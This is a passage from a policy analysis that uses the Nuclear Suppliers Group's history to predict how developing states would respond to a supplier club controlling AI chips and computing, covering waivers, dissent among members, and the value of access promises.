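| A club that only interprets the treaty meets less objection than one that adds to it | Low | Buyers attack an interpretive list as strongly as a new condition |
| Each tightening renews the complaint | High | Several tightenings pass without protest from treaty parties |
| A waiver for a non-party harms the club's legitimacy more than an ordinary refusal | Moderate | Parties keep citing refused orders and rarely mention the waiver |
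| Some members side with the critics | Moderate for a broad club, low for one made up only of chip makers | Members vote together against critical resolutions for a decade |
| Objections change wording and openness more than controls | Moderate | The club drops a condition because buyers object, without pressure from its own companies |
| Parties judge the access promise by what suppliers deliver | High | Parties remain satisfied with a promise that brings them little |

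#### Interpreting the treaty or adding to it

A state has less reason to resist a fair interpretation of a text it has already accepted than to resist a wholly new demand. Developing states accepted the Zangger list more readily than the London guidelines, which is the main evidence for this prediction, though self-interest may explain the difference just as well.

This distinction is harder to maintain for chips. An engineer can judge whether a valve was designed for a centrifuge, but inspecting a chip won't show how many make a "large quantity". Because thresholds become outdated quickly, suppliers would have to revise them often and could describe every cut as interpretation. The distinction has also blurred in the nuclear case, where Maletta and colleagues note that most of the technical work on the lists has moved from the Zangger Committee to the NSG.

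The other differences mostly weaken the prediction further. Because chips have few suppliers and many civilian uses, even a faithful interpretation of the treaty could seriously harm a party. If the suppliers had refused Velia under such an interpretation, it would still have no chips and would probably protest almost as loudly. Rental and free models might make a modest interpretive rule easier to accept, though. A treaty that named a body to revise the limit and gave buyers a hearing there would reduce objections more than calling the rule an "interpretation" would.

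#### Complaints after each tightening

Each new condition falls on states that complied with the old one, giving them a new grievance and a recent example to cite. Developing states complained about the London guidelines in the 1970s and the dual-use list in the 1990s. They now object to making the additional protocol a condition of supply, and their earlier complaints remain.

Most of the differences lead to more complaints. Thresholds become outdated, so they change more often, and controls on general-purpose chips affect more buyers. Without an inspectorate, a state cannot use a good record to win an exemption. Rivalry gives China a reason to publicise each new rule. If rented computing and downloadable models meet most needs, fewer states may complain, but a state planning its own data centre would still object.

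Governments' cautious first replies to the American rule of November 2026 are only weak evidence against this prediction, because those governments had no treaty to cite. A better test would be how they responded to tighter rules after joining a treaty that promised them access.

#### A waiver for an ally

After an ordinary refusal, a buyer may dislike the rule but can still believe that it applies to everyone. A waiver for a state outside the treaty shows that suppliers can set the rule aside when they want to, so a party that has accepted monitoring has reason to ask why it joined. India's waiver weakened the suppliers' case in this way. In 2026 the Non-Aligned group still demanded a ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty "without exception", but it did not name any refused licence.

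Nobody has measured how much legitimacy the NSG lost, but the loss had few visible consequences. No state left the treaty over the waiver, and the group kept working. For an AI club, one could roughly measure the loss by comparing how often treaty parties cite a waiver in official statements with how often they cite refused orders, over the five years after the waiver.

Rivalry makes waivers for allies more likely, and with so few suppliers, it would be obvious who granted them. Without an inspectorate, AI suppliers also could not offer the best defence nuclear suppliers had for the India exception, which was that inspectors could at least watch the civilian plants. But an ordinary refusal matters more for chips than for most nuclear goods. Turning down dozens of hospitals and universities could anger more people than one sale to an ally. Renting out chips could reduce the anger in both cases,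 and quickly revising the threshold might make a waiver unnecessary. The nuclear evidence consists of one formal waiver, so it supports moderate confidence at most.

#### Dissent inside the club

Members of a club have different interests, and some can agree with its critics in public while keeping the advantages of membership. Such a member may also be a large buyer, want to lead developing countries in its region, or value its relations with the rival that the club excludes. At least six NSG members supported China's 2024 resolution at the United Nations. According to Maletta and colleagues, South Africa has consistently stressed the need for balance among the treaty's aims.

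The NSG has 48 members, however, and a club of twelve chip makers would be more like the group of seven that met in London. Most of the states that control the main steps in chip production are American allies with little reason to side with Velia. Dissent would be more likely in a club that grew out of Pax Silica, because several of its members also belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. American pressure on partners to choose a side discourages such dissent, though it may also provoke some.

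A dissenting member of an AI supplier club would be less able to act on its objections than an NSG member is. China sold reactors to Pakistan over other NSG members' objections, but American licensing can reach many chips made abroad. Dissent would therefore appear mainly in speeches and votes. Frequent revisions to the club's thresholds would give a dissenter more chances to hold out for changes, at least if the club decided by consensus. The wide civilian market would also give members a commercial reason to want looser rules, particularly if they feared losing customers to Chinese models.

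Some disputes among suppliers would not confirm the prediction. O'Keefe expects that allies may want procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". A Dutch or Japanese complaint about American dominance would be about relations among suppliers and might not help a country that wants to buy chips.

#### Wording, openness and controls

The nuclear suppliers responded to fifty years of complaints with publication, seminars and gentler language, while most of their conditions became stricter. Suppliers give up little by explaining a rule, but they may lose security or influence by dropping it. Where decisions need consensus, a single member can also keep the rule in place.

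An AI club may well change its controls more often than the NSG does. Chip controls have already been less stable than the NSG's, since Washington dropped its worldwide tiers within four months. General-purpose chips have a large market, so companies will keep pressing governments to loosen the rules, and competition from Chinese models adds to that pressure.

Many of those changes would have little to do with developing states. Suppose the twelve suppliers raise their limit from 1,000 chips to 2,000 because a new generation has made the old chips ordinary. Velia might claim a success, but the suppliers would probably have done the same without its protest. The lack of an inspectorate makes real concessions less likely, and so does rivalry with China, which a loophole for Velia could also help. Buyers have little leverage because there are so few suppliers. Suppliers might instead offer rented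 computing, which would answer part of the complaint without changing the controls.

Openness may also improve less than it did in the nuclear case, because the United States and China already publish their rules and invite comments. Since they have already made these easier concessions, they might eventually have to discuss harder ones.

#### What suppliers deliver

A clause like Article IV sets no quantity, price or date, so parties have little to judge it by except what they receive. The Non-Aligned group's most specific complaint in 2026 was about funding for the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. O'Keefe writes that some in the Global South understandably feel such programmes have fallen short of their aspirations. The argument over Covid vaccines fits the same pattern.

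Delivery should be easier to judge for AI than for nuclear technology. Even without an inspectorate, a government can count the computing hours, trained staff and funds it has received. Because chips and models age quickly, one shipment will not satisfy it for long. They also have many uses, so many ministries could be disappointed. A treaty has to offer more than free Chinese models do. If Velia gets more from a download than from its membership, the promise of access will look empty. With few suppliers, Velia would also know whom to blame, and rivalry would lead it to ask whether allies had received better offers.

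Suppliers could rent out computing at reduced prices or fund data centres that several countries share. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a proposal for groups of states to jointly build large-scale computing for the Global South, which would spread the risk and lower the cost. Even generous supply would not end every dispute. Egypt, for example, is buying power reactors but still rejects the additional protocol as a condition of supply.

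How suppliers deliver the benefits is likely to be the harder problem. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Suppliers will therefore prefer benefits they can switch off, such as rented computing and access to models on their own servers. Those benefits also leave Velia most dependent on the twelve states that refused its order.
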